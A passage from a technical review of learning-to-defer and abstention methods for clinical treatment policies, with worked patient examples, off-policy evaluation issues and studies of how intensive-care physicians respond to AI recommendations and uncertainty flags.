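With ω = 0.92, a working first-line drug scores 1, a working second-line drug 0.92, a failing first-line drug 0.08 and a failing second-line drug 0. Suppose a doctor prescribed a second-line drug that worked, but a first-line drug would have worked too. With a deferral bonus of λ = 0.05, deferring scores 0.97, so the system should recommend the first-line drug instead. With λ = 0.10, deferring scores 1.02, so the system should defer. The bonus determines which mistakes are serious enough to interrupt a doctor for. In practice, the model has to predict these scores from the patient's history.

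The team trained the policy on 11,865 samples from 2007–2013 and tested it on 3,941 from 2014–2016. Doctors had prescribed a drug that didn't work in 11.9% of the test cases and a second-line drug in 33.6%. Without deferral, one version of the policy lowered these rates to 8.9% and 30.4%. When the policy could defer, the team compared it with the doctors only on the patients for whom it made a recommendation.

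| Share deferred | Fewer ineffective prescriptions, among patients not deferred | Fewer second-line prescriptions, among patients not deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 points | 20 points |
| 85% | 3.1 points | 29 points |

Boominathan and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the patients it can help most, but its total benefit falls as it defers more often. Out of 1,000 women, the system with 45% deferral makes 550 recommendations and prevents about 11 ineffective prescriptions. With 85% deferral, it makes 150 and prevents about five. Whether the higher deferral rate is better depends on alert fatigue, doctors' tendency to ignore computer warnings when there are too many. If doctors follow most of the 150 recommendations but would ignore most of the 550, the system with 85% deferral helps more patients.

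Their bonus also has the opposite sign from the cost c in the comparison above, because the two assume different routines. The bonus suits a routine in which doctors prescribe as usual and the system only corrects them, so each recommendation interrupts a doctor and deferring adds no work. The cost c applies when doctors normally follow the system, since each deferral then requires a fresh assessment. A hospital has to know which routine it has before it can set a value for deferral.

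### Learning when to defer together with what to recommend

In *Consistent estimators for learning to defer to an expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model and its deferral rule together, rather than adding the rule afterwards, for problems in which each case has a known correct answer. Training them together helps when the model is too simple to fit every patient. A linear model, for example, can fit the remaining patients better if it doesn't have to handle those whom doctors already treat well.

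In the notation of Ghoummaid and Shalit, who build on this method, the aim is to minimise

average of [ C(x, π(x)) if the system recommends, or C_defer if it defers ]

where C(x, a) is the cost of recommending treatment a to a patient with measurements x. A computer can't easily minimise this directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves every recommendation as it was and then suddenly flips one. The method therefore gives each option j a weight

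w_j = (highest cost of any option) − (cost of option j)

and minimises −Σ w_j · log p_j, where p_j is the probability that the model assigns to option j. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same choices as the original aim.

For patient B, let the cost be the probability of death and consider only fluids, a vasopressor and deferral. The costs are 0.34, 0.38 and 0.31 + 0.01 = 0.32, which give weights of 0.04, 0 and 0.06. The loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to these weights, at 40% for fluids and 60% for deferral. The system defers because deferral has the highest probability. The 60% comes from the relative costs and isn't the probability that the doctor will do better.

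### Abstaining where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* avoids modelling the clinician by assuming a fixed result. For a choice between two treatments, a system that abstains receives

(outcome with treatment 1 + outcome with treatment 0) / 2 + p

Abstaining earns the average outcome of choosing between the two treatments by coin toss, plus a bonus p. If both outcomes were known, abstaining would be best whenever they differed by less than 2p.

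Since nobody knows the outcomes, the algorithm looks for disagreement among good policies:

1. Divide the records into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value within a chosen class, such as decision trees with three levels.
3. Collect every other policy in the class whose value is nearly as high. The tolerance shrinks with more data and widens for policies that differ from the best one on many patients.
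4. Turn each of these into an abstaining policy, which recommends a treatment where it agrees with the best policy and abstains where it doesn't.
5. Use the second half of the records to pick the abstaining policy with the highest value, including the bonus.

The algorithm never estimates the treatment effect for an individual patient, which is often much harder than finding a good rule. The main result is an upper limit on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best policy in the class. Without abstention, this limit generally shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so 100 times as many patients reduce it to a tenth. With the bonus, the same increase reduces it to roughly a hundredth, because the policy no longer has to decide the close cases.

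The limit shrinks faster partly because the abstention bonus counts towards the policy's value. If abstention brings no bonus and the system chooses at random between treatments for those patients, the limit again shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The results also assume that there is no hidden confounding and that every patient had a reasonable chance of each treatment, which rules out patients like B. The published tests use artificial data.

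A fixed bonus is hard to justify in a hospital because the doctor's advantage over a coin toss varies between patients. B's doctor achieves 0.68 after the deferral cost, and a coin toss between fluids and a vasopressor achieves 0.64, so p should be 0.04. For A, the doctor achieves 0.805 and the coin toss 0.815, so p should be −0.01. The same calculation with C's two leading options also gives about −0.01. If p were 0.01 for everyone and the outcomes were known, the system would abstain for A, whose treatments differ by less than two points, and recommend fluids for B. Both choices differ from those in the first comparison. The method fits better where abstaining leads to a safe default that works about equally well for all patients.

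### When the doctor sees what the records lack

Hidden confounding makes a policy less reliable and a doctor more useful, because the doctor can see things that affected past treatment choices but were not recorded. If doctors chose treatments partly by how strong a patient looked, and the records leave this out, comparing treatments from those records gives biased results. The doctor at the bedside can still see how strong the current patient looks.

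Gao and Yin built a deferral method on this idea in 2023 and later published it as *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (2025). They use the sensitivity model described earlier, in which Γ limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment. Their method weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received. It finds each policy's worst case across all the probabilities that Γ allows, then selects the policy whose worst case is best. Ghoummaid and Shalit point out that this kind of weighting effectively uses only the patients whose recorded treatment largely agrees with the proposed policy. A few patients who received rare treatments can then dominate the result.

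They replace the weights with ranges for the expected outcomes, again calculated for a chosen Γ. The cost of recommending treatment a instead of the alternative a′ is the largest loss it could plausibly cause:

cost of recommending a = u(s, a′) − ℓ(s, a)

For deferral, they compare the recorded outcome y with what the treatment the doctor rejected, a′, might have achieved:

cautious cost of deferring = ℓ(s, a′) − y
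optimistic cost of deferring = u(s, a′) − y

The optimistic version, named for its trust in the model, assigns a higher cost to deferral, so the system defers less often. The costs then become weights in Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

For patient C, the choice between the cautious and optimistic versions determines whether the system defers. With Γ = 1.5, the combination's range ends at 0.675 and the vasopressor's starts at 0.625, so the cost of recommending a vasopressor is 0.05. The cost of recommending both treatments is about 0.24. Suppose half of the patients in this comparison received each option, with recorded survival of 0.70 and 0.61. The average cautious cost of deferring is then about −0.09, which is lower than 0.05, so the system defers. The average optimistic cost of deferring is about 0.06, which is higher than 0.05, so the system recommends a vasopressor. Ghoummaid and Shalit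 advise choosing between the versions according to the use case.

Li and colleagues object that the deferral cost includes a single patient's raw outcome. Among patients like C who received a vasopressor, the cautious cost is about −0.49 for one who survived and 0.51 for one who died, although their doctors made the same decision for the same reasons. This noise averages out over many similar patients but not over 19, and the method is least stable for the patients most in need of deferral.

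Ghoummaid and Shalit note that Γ can be adjusted until the system defers as often as the hospital wants. But Γ then no longer reflects what anyone believes about hidden factors. A hospital short of doctors would set it low to reduce deferrals, and would in effect be assuming that its records are less confounded, even though a shortage of doctors is no evidence of that.

They prove that, under their assumptions, the combined system does better than either the expert or the model alone. In their experiments, it also beat Gao and Yin's method. Li and colleagues report even better results with the overlap method. Both comparisons used synthetic and partly synthetic data with two treatments, and both assume that the doctor who takes over would act as the doctors in the records did. A senior doctor's choices may reflect an impression of the patient that a trainee wouldn't form, in which case the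 trainee would do worse than the records suggest.

### Deferring early in a course of treatment

A patient with low blood pressure may need a treatment decision every hour, and a policy can defer to the clinician too late. Suppose a policy keeps recommending fluids for a patient whose lungs are slowly filling with fluid. Each dose raises the blood pressure for the next hour, so a deferral rule based only on the next hour's result won't defer until that result is bad. By then, a doctor can no longer undo the damage.

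*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes Sequential Learning-to-Defer, a method for this problem. It starts from a fixed policy that a hospital has received from elsewhere and may not be allowed to change. The hospital has records of how its own doctors treat patients and wants to know when to follow the policy and when to rely on the doctors.

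At each step, the method compares a plan in which the doctor decides now with one in which the policy decides now. In both plans, the deferral rule determines who decides at each later step, so the comparison measures how postponing a deferral by one step affects the outcome. In an invented example, the probability of survival might be 0.69 if the doctor takes over now and 0.64 if the doctor takes over after one more dose of fluid. Even with a penalty of 0.01 for deferring, the doctor should take over now, however good the current blood pressure looks.

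Both values depend on a model of how patients change under treatment, which is itself uncertain. The method therefore draws many plausible models from a posterior distribution, and the system defers if

P( V_policy now < V_doctor now − c ) > τ

Here V_policy now and V_doctor now are the values of the two plans, and P is the share of sampled models in which deferring now is better even after subtracting the penalty for deferring. If this holds in 70 of 100 models and the threshold τ is 0.6, the doctor decides.

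The calculation works backwards:

1. Start with a rule that never defers.
2. Draw a sample of models.
3. At the last step, calculate both values for every patient state in each model, and update the deferral rule with the share of models that favour the doctor.
4. Move one step earlier and repeat, using the updated rule for all later steps.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled records to refine the shares.

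Joshi and colleagues estimate a separate model for each time step because a treatment's effect can change over time, for example when HIV becomes resistant to a drug. Using separate models requires few assumptions about how patients change, but it leaves less data to estimate each model. Adding time to the state would cause the same problem in Tang and colleagues' sepsis data.

#### Results in four tests

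The first test was artificial, with eight states and 15 steps. One state carried a penalty of −5 and all others a reward of 1. The policy chose badly in three states that led towards the penalty, and the better action changed partway through. The second test used a diabetes simulator that gradually turned each patient into a different one over 24 hours. The other two tests used records of 32,960 people with HIV, whose treatment was followed in steps of four to six months. Deferring meant switching to the second-line drugs in standard guidelines in the first HIV test, and to a therapy specified by clinical collaborators in the second.

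| Average value (higher is better, scales differ between columns) | Artificial | Diabetes | HIV, first case | HIV, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| "Doctor" alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 8.03 | 36.93 | 14.79 | 8.75 |
| Share of decisions it deferred | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |
| Same method, judging only the immediate reward | 5.58 | 36.82 | 9.67 | 4.59 |
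| Same method, with one sampled model | 8.01 | 36.68 | 9.31 | 6.49 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.37 | −15.16 | 3.82 | 4.73 |

The combination scored higher than both the policy and the doctor in every test. In the artificial test, even a policy that did very badly on its own was useful in the states where it chose well. The system deferred in the three risky states, before the patient reached the penalty, while the version that judged only the immediate reward deferred once the patient had reached it.

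Looking ahead made little difference in the diabetes simulator, where insulin acts quickly and the effects of a bad decision soon appear. Sampling many models mattered mainly for HIV, the only task that used real patient data. In the first HIV case, however, the method's lead over the doctor was only about twice its standard error.

The values leave out the cost of deferral, and they are the best that each method achieved after tuning. No individual doctor took over a decision in any of the tests. The diabetes test used a simulated policy with some random choices in place of a doctor, and the HIV test used fixed therapies. The results support comparing long-term outcomes before deferring, but they can't show how much a doctor with a bedside scan would add. If the method estimated the value of deferring to B's doctor from past practice, it would follow the policy and give fluids.

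#### Explaining a deferral

A doctor who takes over will want to know why. Joshi and colleagues divide the uncertainty about the final outcome into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance of the average outcome between models

The first part is chance variation and the second is model uncertainty, the same distinction that Nanayakkara and colleagues draw. Only model uncertainty shrinks with more data. If it is large, they suggest that a doctor with a rare case might consult several experts. Model uncertainty was 34 out of a total of 3,418, or 1%, in one example from the diabetes simulator, and also about 1% in the artificial test. They conclude that more data would generally not help in such cases.

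The percentage is a misleading basis for that conclusion. Patient B's estimated probability of surviving on a vasopressor is 0.62, so the variance of the outcome, survival or death, is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The standard error of 0.112 contributes a variance of only 0.013, about 5% of the total, yet B is the patient for whom more data would help most. For an outcome like survival, chance variation is nearly always the larger part, even when nobody knows which treatment is better. It would be more useful to show the doctor how the model uncertainty compares with the estimated difference between the treatments. For B, that difference is 0.04 and its standard error is 0.116, so the records can't show which drug is better.

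### Asking for information instead

B's doctor does better than the policy because the doctor has a scan that the policy lacks. If the system could request the scan and knew how patients with each result respond, it could also reach 0.69. Requesting the scan would be worthwhile if it cost less than the 0.03 it gains, and better than deferring if it cost less than the 0.01 that a deferral costs.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) concerns diagnosis rather than treatment, but it tests whether a system chooses sensibly when it has more than one way to avoid a decision. Versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT could name a diagnosis, ask for one more item of information or hand the case to a clinician. Each of 50 synthetic patients appeared four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their information revealed, which made 200 cases. The models received no indication of how much information was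 still hidden.

At least two of the models chose different options in 137 of the 200 cases. With all the information revealed, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more information in 50%. Switching models could therefore sharply change a hospital's number of deferrals, even with the same patients and instructions.

For Qwen, the researchers also tested whether its questions were useful by comparing, in 105 cases, the effect of answering the question it had chosen with that of answering a random one. Qwen made a diagnosis more often after its own question (68% against 57%), but the share of cases with a correct diagnosis rose only from 38% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the diagnoses it made, 65% were correct after its own question and 67% after a random one. The extra information seems to have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis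 without making its diagnoses more accurate.

They then removed the option to ask, so that Qwen could only decide or abstain.

| Qwen's results in 200 cases | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| Accuracy when it decided | 77% | 72% |

With three options, Qwen lost 43 of the simpler version's 105 correct diagnoses and still made almost as many wrong ones. However, 14 of the simpler version's 32 wrong diagnoses became correct or went to a clinician, and 15 of its 63 abstentions became correct diagnoses.

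Yang and Wu point out that the data contain the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right choice among deciding, asking and deferring. Deferring a case that the model would have diagnosed correctly may be acceptable if the model would have been right only by luck. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system that can ask questions will use that option well. For a treatment policy, the value of a question can be calculated from how much the answer would change the expected outcome, provided that the records show how patients with each answer responded, which they don't for B's scan.

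### Setting the threshold

The threshold should depend on how large the possible mistakes are. Suppose that the doctor would do better than the policy by an amount G with probability q, and worse by an amount L otherwise. Deferring has a higher expected value if

q · G − (1 − q) · L > c, which means q > (L + c) / (G + L)

With c = 0.01, G = 0.10 and L = 0.05, the hospital should defer if the doctor has more than a 40% chance of doing better. If G is only 0.02, the chance must be above 86%. Sequential Learning-to-Defer uses one value of τ for all patients, so it treats a 60% chance of preventing a large loss the same as a 60% chance of preventing a small one. Averaging the difference in value across the sampled models, and deferring if the average is above c, would account for both the probability and the size of the difference.

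Joshi and colleagues recommend that clinical experts set c, with a lower value in critical care than in chronic care so that the system defers more readily there. This makes sense for the patient being treated, who may die from a bad decision. But critical-care doctors have the least time to spare, and spending it on one patient may harm another.

A deferral rate that looks moderate in a study can be unmanageable on a ward. A policy that makes hourly recommendations for a 20-bed unit makes 480 a day. If it deferred 40% of them, as in the diabetes test, doctors would have to make 192 extra assessments. At five minutes each, that is 16 hours of work a day. Making recommendations every four hours would reduce the work to about four hours a day. Many of the deferrals would concern the same patient in nearly the same condition, so one assessment could apply until that condition changes.

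When time is limited, the hospital should defer the patients with the largest expected gain first. Take an invented group of 200 patients:

| Number of patients | Gain in survival if the doctor decides, before the cost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.03 |
| 70 (mostly ties) | 0.005 |
| 100 | None or negative |

Suppose the doctor's time for each deferred patient is valued at 0.01 lives. Deferring the first 30 patients saves 1.1 lives and uses time worth 0.3, a net gain of 0.8. Adding the 70 near-ties reduces the net gain to 0.45. If doctors have time for only 20 assessments, the net gain is 0.6, and a patient who would gain 0.02 should no longer be deferred, even though that exceeds the 0.01 value of the doctor's time. Ranking patients by ambiguity alone could fill all 20 places with near-ties.

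The effect of deferring also depends on the time and equipment available. B's doctor achieves 0.69 only with enough time to do the scan. If there is no time for it on a busy night, the doctor's expected result may fall below the policy's 0.66, in which case deferring does harm. A hospital should therefore estimate doctors' results separately for busy and quiet shifts, and by whether a scanner and someone trained to use it are available.

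A deferral rule also has to specify what happens while the patient waits. Yang and Wu warn that unnecessary deferral can delay care, and low blood pressure can damage organs before a doctor arrives. For B, the estimates don't show whether fluids or a vasopressor is better, but they do rule out doing nothing. A deferral for B should therefore come with a time limit and an interim treatment the clinical team has agreed on beforehand.

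## Testing whether the flags are right and whether they help clinicians

A policy can flag a patient by deferring to the doctor, listing several treatments or warning that there is little data. Each flag means that a single recommendation would be unreliable. A hospital needs to know whether the policy does worse on flagged patients, and whether doctors make better decisions when they see the flags. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a policy in six rungs. The lower four cover the definition of the problem, what the records can support, the estimated value and stress tests. The upper two are prospective studies and monitoring after launch. Zhao finds that most of the literature is retrospective.

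### Simulated patients whose best treatment is known

Real records don't show how patients would have responded to treatments they didn't receive, so the first test uses simulated patients. The analyst starts with a model of how patients change under treatment and computes the true action values from it. Simulated doctors then treat simulated patients to produce a set of records. The analyst trains the policy on these records and compares its flags with the true values.

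Suppose the policy recommends a clearly worse treatment in 100 of 1,000 simulated states, and it flags 200 states, including 70 of those 100. The flags are informative, because 200 states picked at random would include only about 20 of the errors. The analyst should score ties separately, because a flag on a tie such as patient A is correct even though neither leading treatment is a mistake.

For sepsis, researchers can use ICU-Sepsis, a published model with 716 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, built from MIMIC-III. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses simulated records from a simplified version of this model to test methods for estimating a policy's value. The paper describes this as a semi-synthetic evaluation, not a test of treatment effectiveness.

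That caution also applies to flags. The "true" values in such a simulator come from real records and include any confounding in them. If doctors gave vasopressors to stronger patients, the inflated survival rate becomes the simulator's true value, and a policy that fails to flag the problem still passes the test. To test for hidden confounding, the analyst has to let the simulated doctors use a measurement and then delete it from the records before training.

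*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a simulator that addresses a different weakness. It fits a separate model to each patient, so two patients with the same measurements can respond differently to the same drug. A good policy should flag states where this happens, such as patient A's, in which the measurements don't show whether the heart is weak or strong. But each model combines only one patient's record with built-in equations about physiology. If that patient never received a vasopressor, the simulated response to one is largely an assumption.

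### How many errors remain after deferral

A flag usually comes from applying a threshold to a score, so the analyst should test many thresholds. For each one, the system defers the patients with the highest scores, and the analyst calculates the average error among the rest. This error should fall quickly as the share of patients deferred rises. Deferring patients at random leaves the average error unchanged, so a useful score has to bring the error well below that level.

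The table applies this to 1,000 invented patients (600 like A, 100 like B and 300 like C), of whom the system defers 100. Avoidable deaths are the expected losses calculated earlier, which were 2 per 1,000 patients like A, 29 per 1,000 like B and almost none for patients like C. The last column uses the doctors' invented survival rates from earlier and does not account for their time.

| Patients deferred (all numbers invented) | Avoidable deaths per 1,000 patients not deferred | Change in survivors among all 1,000 |
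|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| 100 with the smallest action gap (all like A) | 4.3 | −0.5 |
| 100 with the largest expected loss (all like B) | 1.3 | +3.0 |

Ranking by the action gap does slightly worse than chance in the first column, because it uses its deferrals on ties and leaves every patient like B with a doubtful recommendation. The order can differ in the second column, where random deferral leads to the most deaths because it hands over patients like C, whom the policy treats better than doctors do. A study that reports only the error among the remaining patients would not show this.

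### Estimating the result from real records

With real patients, the analyst has to estimate both columns by off-policy evaluation. The most common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would do. A patient's weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] · [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] · …

with one ratio for each decision. Here π is the new policy's probability of the treatment that the patient received, and μ is the behaviour policy's. Pei and colleagues designed their language-model policy so that π has an exact formula, which makes this calculation possible. The estimated value is then the weighted average of the patients' outcomes R:

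V = Σ w · R / Σ w

If a few patients have very large weights, the average depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size shows how serious this is:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If one patient has a weight of 20 and nine have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 29² / 409, or about 2, so the ten patients provide about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

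Long stays make the weights more uneven because the ratios multiply. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared a treatment policy with doctors' recorded choices in MIMIC-IV. The policy matched 67.6% of the doctors' decisions about fluid volume and 90.5% of those about vasopressors. If these matches were independent, both decisions would agree in about 61% of the four-hour steps. Over 30 steps, the average for the training patients, the chance of agreement at every step would be about four in ten million. Real matches cluster in patients who need little treatment, so more patients match throughout their stay than this suggests, but their treatment was seldom in doubt.

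Estimates are weakest where doctors rarely used an option. If a hospital keeps 30% of its records for testing, about six of the 19 patients like B who received a vasopressor would be in the test set. With a survival rate near 62%, the 95% interval would extend almost 40 percentage points to either side. The evaluation can't show whether the flag on B was right, because it lacks the same data the policy lacked.

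Deferring such patients makes the overall score more precise, because the combined system then does whatever the doctors did and the ratio for those patients is 1. But the score then counts only past results for B's doctor, which leaves out the benefit of a heart scan.

Fitted Q evaluation avoids importance weights by learning the action values of a given policy from the recorded transitions. It is more stable than importance weighting but relies on the learned model being right. Rhee used it for the stroke registry, where the effective sample size was 48 times below the study's threshold for importance weighting. Across about 450 runs, estimates of the policy's value taken directly from its own action values were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q evaluation. Many ambiguity scores start from the policy's own action values, so a hospital should check those values against a separate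 evaluation before it trusts the gaps between them.

Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimator and reporting the effective sample size and the share of decisions without reliable support in the records. If the estimators disagree, researchers should report that as a result rather than choose the more favourable number. Even if they agree, the same hidden confounding can bias them all.

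A policy can also score well yet behave in ways that make no medical sense. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes an audit for this, which changes a patient's measurements in a controlled way and checks the policy's response against sepsis guidelines. An analyst could audit flags similarly, for example by checking that deleting a patient's lactate result does not make the policy more certain.

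### Varying the reward in a ventilation study

Off-policy scores also depend on the reward. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much the reward matters, using 1,118 admissions of Dutch patients with severe COVID-19. Their policies chose two ventilator settings every hour, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Doctors don't agree on the best value for either setting.

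The reward combined short-term changes in gas exchange with final results, including death and length of stay. The team trained models with six different weightings of the two parts, then scored each promising policy under the five weightings it had not been trained on, a step they call cross off-policy evaluation. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under their own weighting, but only 9,635 of these (56%) also passed the cross-evaluation.

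Passing is a useful but limited requirement. The test set held about 335 admissions, 30% of the total, and the team then selected the top 100 policies from many candidates. Such selection favours policies that scored well on those patients by chance. If all six scores come from the same admissions, changing the reward can't remove that effect. One model with excellent scores also placed an unusually low value on one combination of high pressure and high oxygen. The team considered this bias a possible reason to reject the model, and concluded that off-policy scores alone are not enough.

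Varying the weights may be more useful for individual patients, as in the earlier check for side effects missing from the reward.

Roggeveen and colleagues also restricted the policies to changing a setting by at most one step up or down while the patient was on the ventilator. This keeps the policies closer to what doctors do and avoids abrupt, possibly dangerous changes. However, it also rules out a large change when a patient needs one, and the team notes that doctors' decisions could then be better than the policy's.

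They propose a bedside alert based on "delta-Q", the value of the policy's action minus that of the doctor's. Delta-Q needs careful interpretation because an unrestricted policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so the doctor's action can never have a higher estimated value. Like the action gap, delta-Q also doesn't show how precise the estimates are.

### Whether the policy does worse on ambiguous patients

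Sivaraman and colleagues came close to testing a flag on real records. Their system finds the 100 recorded cases most similar to the patient, compares their death rates under each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. They estimated its value for 6,928 patients it had not trained on, and overall it scored 2.97 above the doctors (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61).

They then separated complex cases in four ways. Two of these use the system's own ambiguity flags, which mark patients with at least four plausible treatments or with plausible treatments that differ widely.

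| Complex cases | System minus doctors (95% interval) | Change from the other patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| At least four plausible treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| High severity score | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

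The system lost its advantage where treatments differed widely, but not where patients were merely sicker. This result supports using disagreement between plausible treatments as a flag. It doesn't show that deferring those patients would help, because every interval in the middle column includes zero.

The way the system chooses treatments probably contributes to the problem. When 100 similar cases are split among many treatments, some death rates are based on only a few patients, so the bias from picking the lowest rate is large. A system that accounted for the precision of each rate might do better on the same patients.

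The overall advantage is also hard to take literally. The study used the reward function from Nanayakkara and colleagues, in which survival and death differ by 30 points. If the 2.97-point advantage came entirely from survival, it would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, which seems too many for a change in fluids and vasopressors.

### Flags that should last and flags that should fade

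The bootstrap test for decision regions also works for flags. The analyst retrains the policy on resampled patients and measures what share of the originally flagged patients are flagged again. If the system flags 20% of patients each time, about 20% of the original group would be flagged again by chance, so a rate of 60% shows real but incomplete agreement.

A flag may disappear for a good reason in later years or at another hospital. A's flag should return wherever fluids and a vasopressor work about equally well. B's flag should disappear at a hospital whose doctors often start with a vasopressor, because its records can show how the two treatments compare. If B's flag disappears even though no more patients received that drug, the flag is unreliable. The system should therefore store the cause of each flag along with the flag.

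Zhao warns that splitting records at random hides changes over time and differences between institutions, and recommends testing on records from later dates and other sites. The policy can also change the records used to test it next. If doctors always follow its advice to give vasopressors to patients like C, new records will show no other treatment for these patients. After some years, the hospital will have no recent comparison with other treatments, and a policy trained only on the new records will probably flag patients for whom the choice once looked clear.

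### Uneven deferral between patient groups

Groups with fewer records have wider intervals, so a system that flags uncertainty will tend to defer patients from those groups more often. In a hypothetical hospital, it might defer 15% of patients from a group that makes up 80% of admissions and 40% of all other patients. The overall deferral rate would be 20%, which would not reveal the difference.

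Whether this is unfair depends on what happens to patients after they are deferred. A deferred patient may get a senior doctor's full attention or may wait an hour for it. The analyst should therefore compare waiting times and outcomes after deferral, as well as deferral rates. Zhao notes that equal treatment, equal benefit and equal outcomes are different goals, and that no single measure can determine which is right.

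Too few flags can also harm a group. If doctors have consistently undertreated some patients, and the records omit why those patients did badly, the policy may learn with apparent certainty that treatment doesn't help them. In a simulation, where the errors are known, comparing errors among unflagged patients in each group can reveal this. On real records, comparisons between small groups are imprecise. With 10 deferrals among 50 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, so a similar rate in another group is poor evidence that the policy treats both groups equally.

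### One recommendation or several

A correct flag helps patients only if physicians act on it well. Sivaraman and colleagues tested three ways of presenting advice in a preregistered experiment with 228 US critical-care physicians. Each physician chose treatments for four to six difficult sepsis cases and saw the system's advice for all but one. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the team counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

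| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The advice was mostly poor, but physicians who saw a single recommendation often improved on it by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. They did this more often when the advice was bad.

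Lists were less helpful. Physicians chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the same treatments without advice. The shift was about as large for poor lists as for good ones. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

This is evidence against listing options as a general protection from bad advice, but it is weaker evidence about the lists that a set-valued policy would produce. The system listed the treatments with the lowest estimated death rates, without intervals, so it could omit a good treatment because a few patients who received it happened to die. It also listed options for every case, whether or not they were tied. The experts' ratings measure agreement with specialists, who may be wrong about which patients would survive.

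Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, tested lists of treatments that really were similar. In written cases, 402 US primary-care physicians could keep an existing plan or switch to an anti-inflammatory drug. They switched in 44.0% of decisions when offered one drug and in 62.1% when offered two or more. In a case about replacing an opioid, physicians switched at similar rates, 55% to 59%, whether they were offered two, three or four alternatives.

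An older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite, with doctors keeping to the existing plan more often when a second alternative made the choice harder. The new trial is larger and gives some reassurance that a short list of alternatives doesn't deter doctors from switching. But it counted both staying and switching as reasonable, so it can't show that the decisions improved. Someone picking at random would also switch more often with a longer list, half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. The opioid case is evidence against random choice as the whole explanation, because switching didn't keep rising with more alternatives.

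### What doctors do with signs of uncertainty

An earlier experiment by members of Sivaraman's team came closer to showing the strength of the evidence. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians each chose treatments for four patients from MIMIC-IV while thinking aloud. They received no advice for the first patient, only a recommendation from a copy of the AI Clinician for the second, and an explanation of the patient's state for the third. For the fourth, they saw a bar chart of five treatments, ranked by estimated value and coloured by how often doctors had used each one. The team had noticed that the AI Clinician often gave several treatments similar values.

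Clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% without seeing it. With the chart, they rated cases as 1.08 points harder on a seven-point scale than without AI (95% interval 0.46 to 1.71). The chart always came last, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the increase. The team suggests that the chart led clinicians to consider more factors, which would be useful for patient B but mostly wasted effort for patient C.

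The clinicians' comments show both benefits and dangers. One accepted advice to start a vasopressor because the choice seemed "a coin toss anyway", which is a reasonable way to treat a tie. Another dropped a plan to use vasopressors after seeing that few doctors had done so. For a patient like B, a clinician who reacted that way would be mistaking a rarely used treatment for a bad one. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs. This fits the argument for deferring when such a test could settle the choice.

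Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared the effect of AI advice with that of seeing what other doctors had prescribed. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses for 16 written cases. AI advice moved fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen without advice. Seeing other doctors' doses moved them by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made little difference. The advice contained no ranges or measures of certainty. The team suggests that doctors might follow it more closely if it did, though that would be an improvement only if the measures were right.

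Doctors' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they followed the advice. A hospital testing a flag should therefore measure how it affects clinicians' decisions rather than rely on a survey of whether staff like it.

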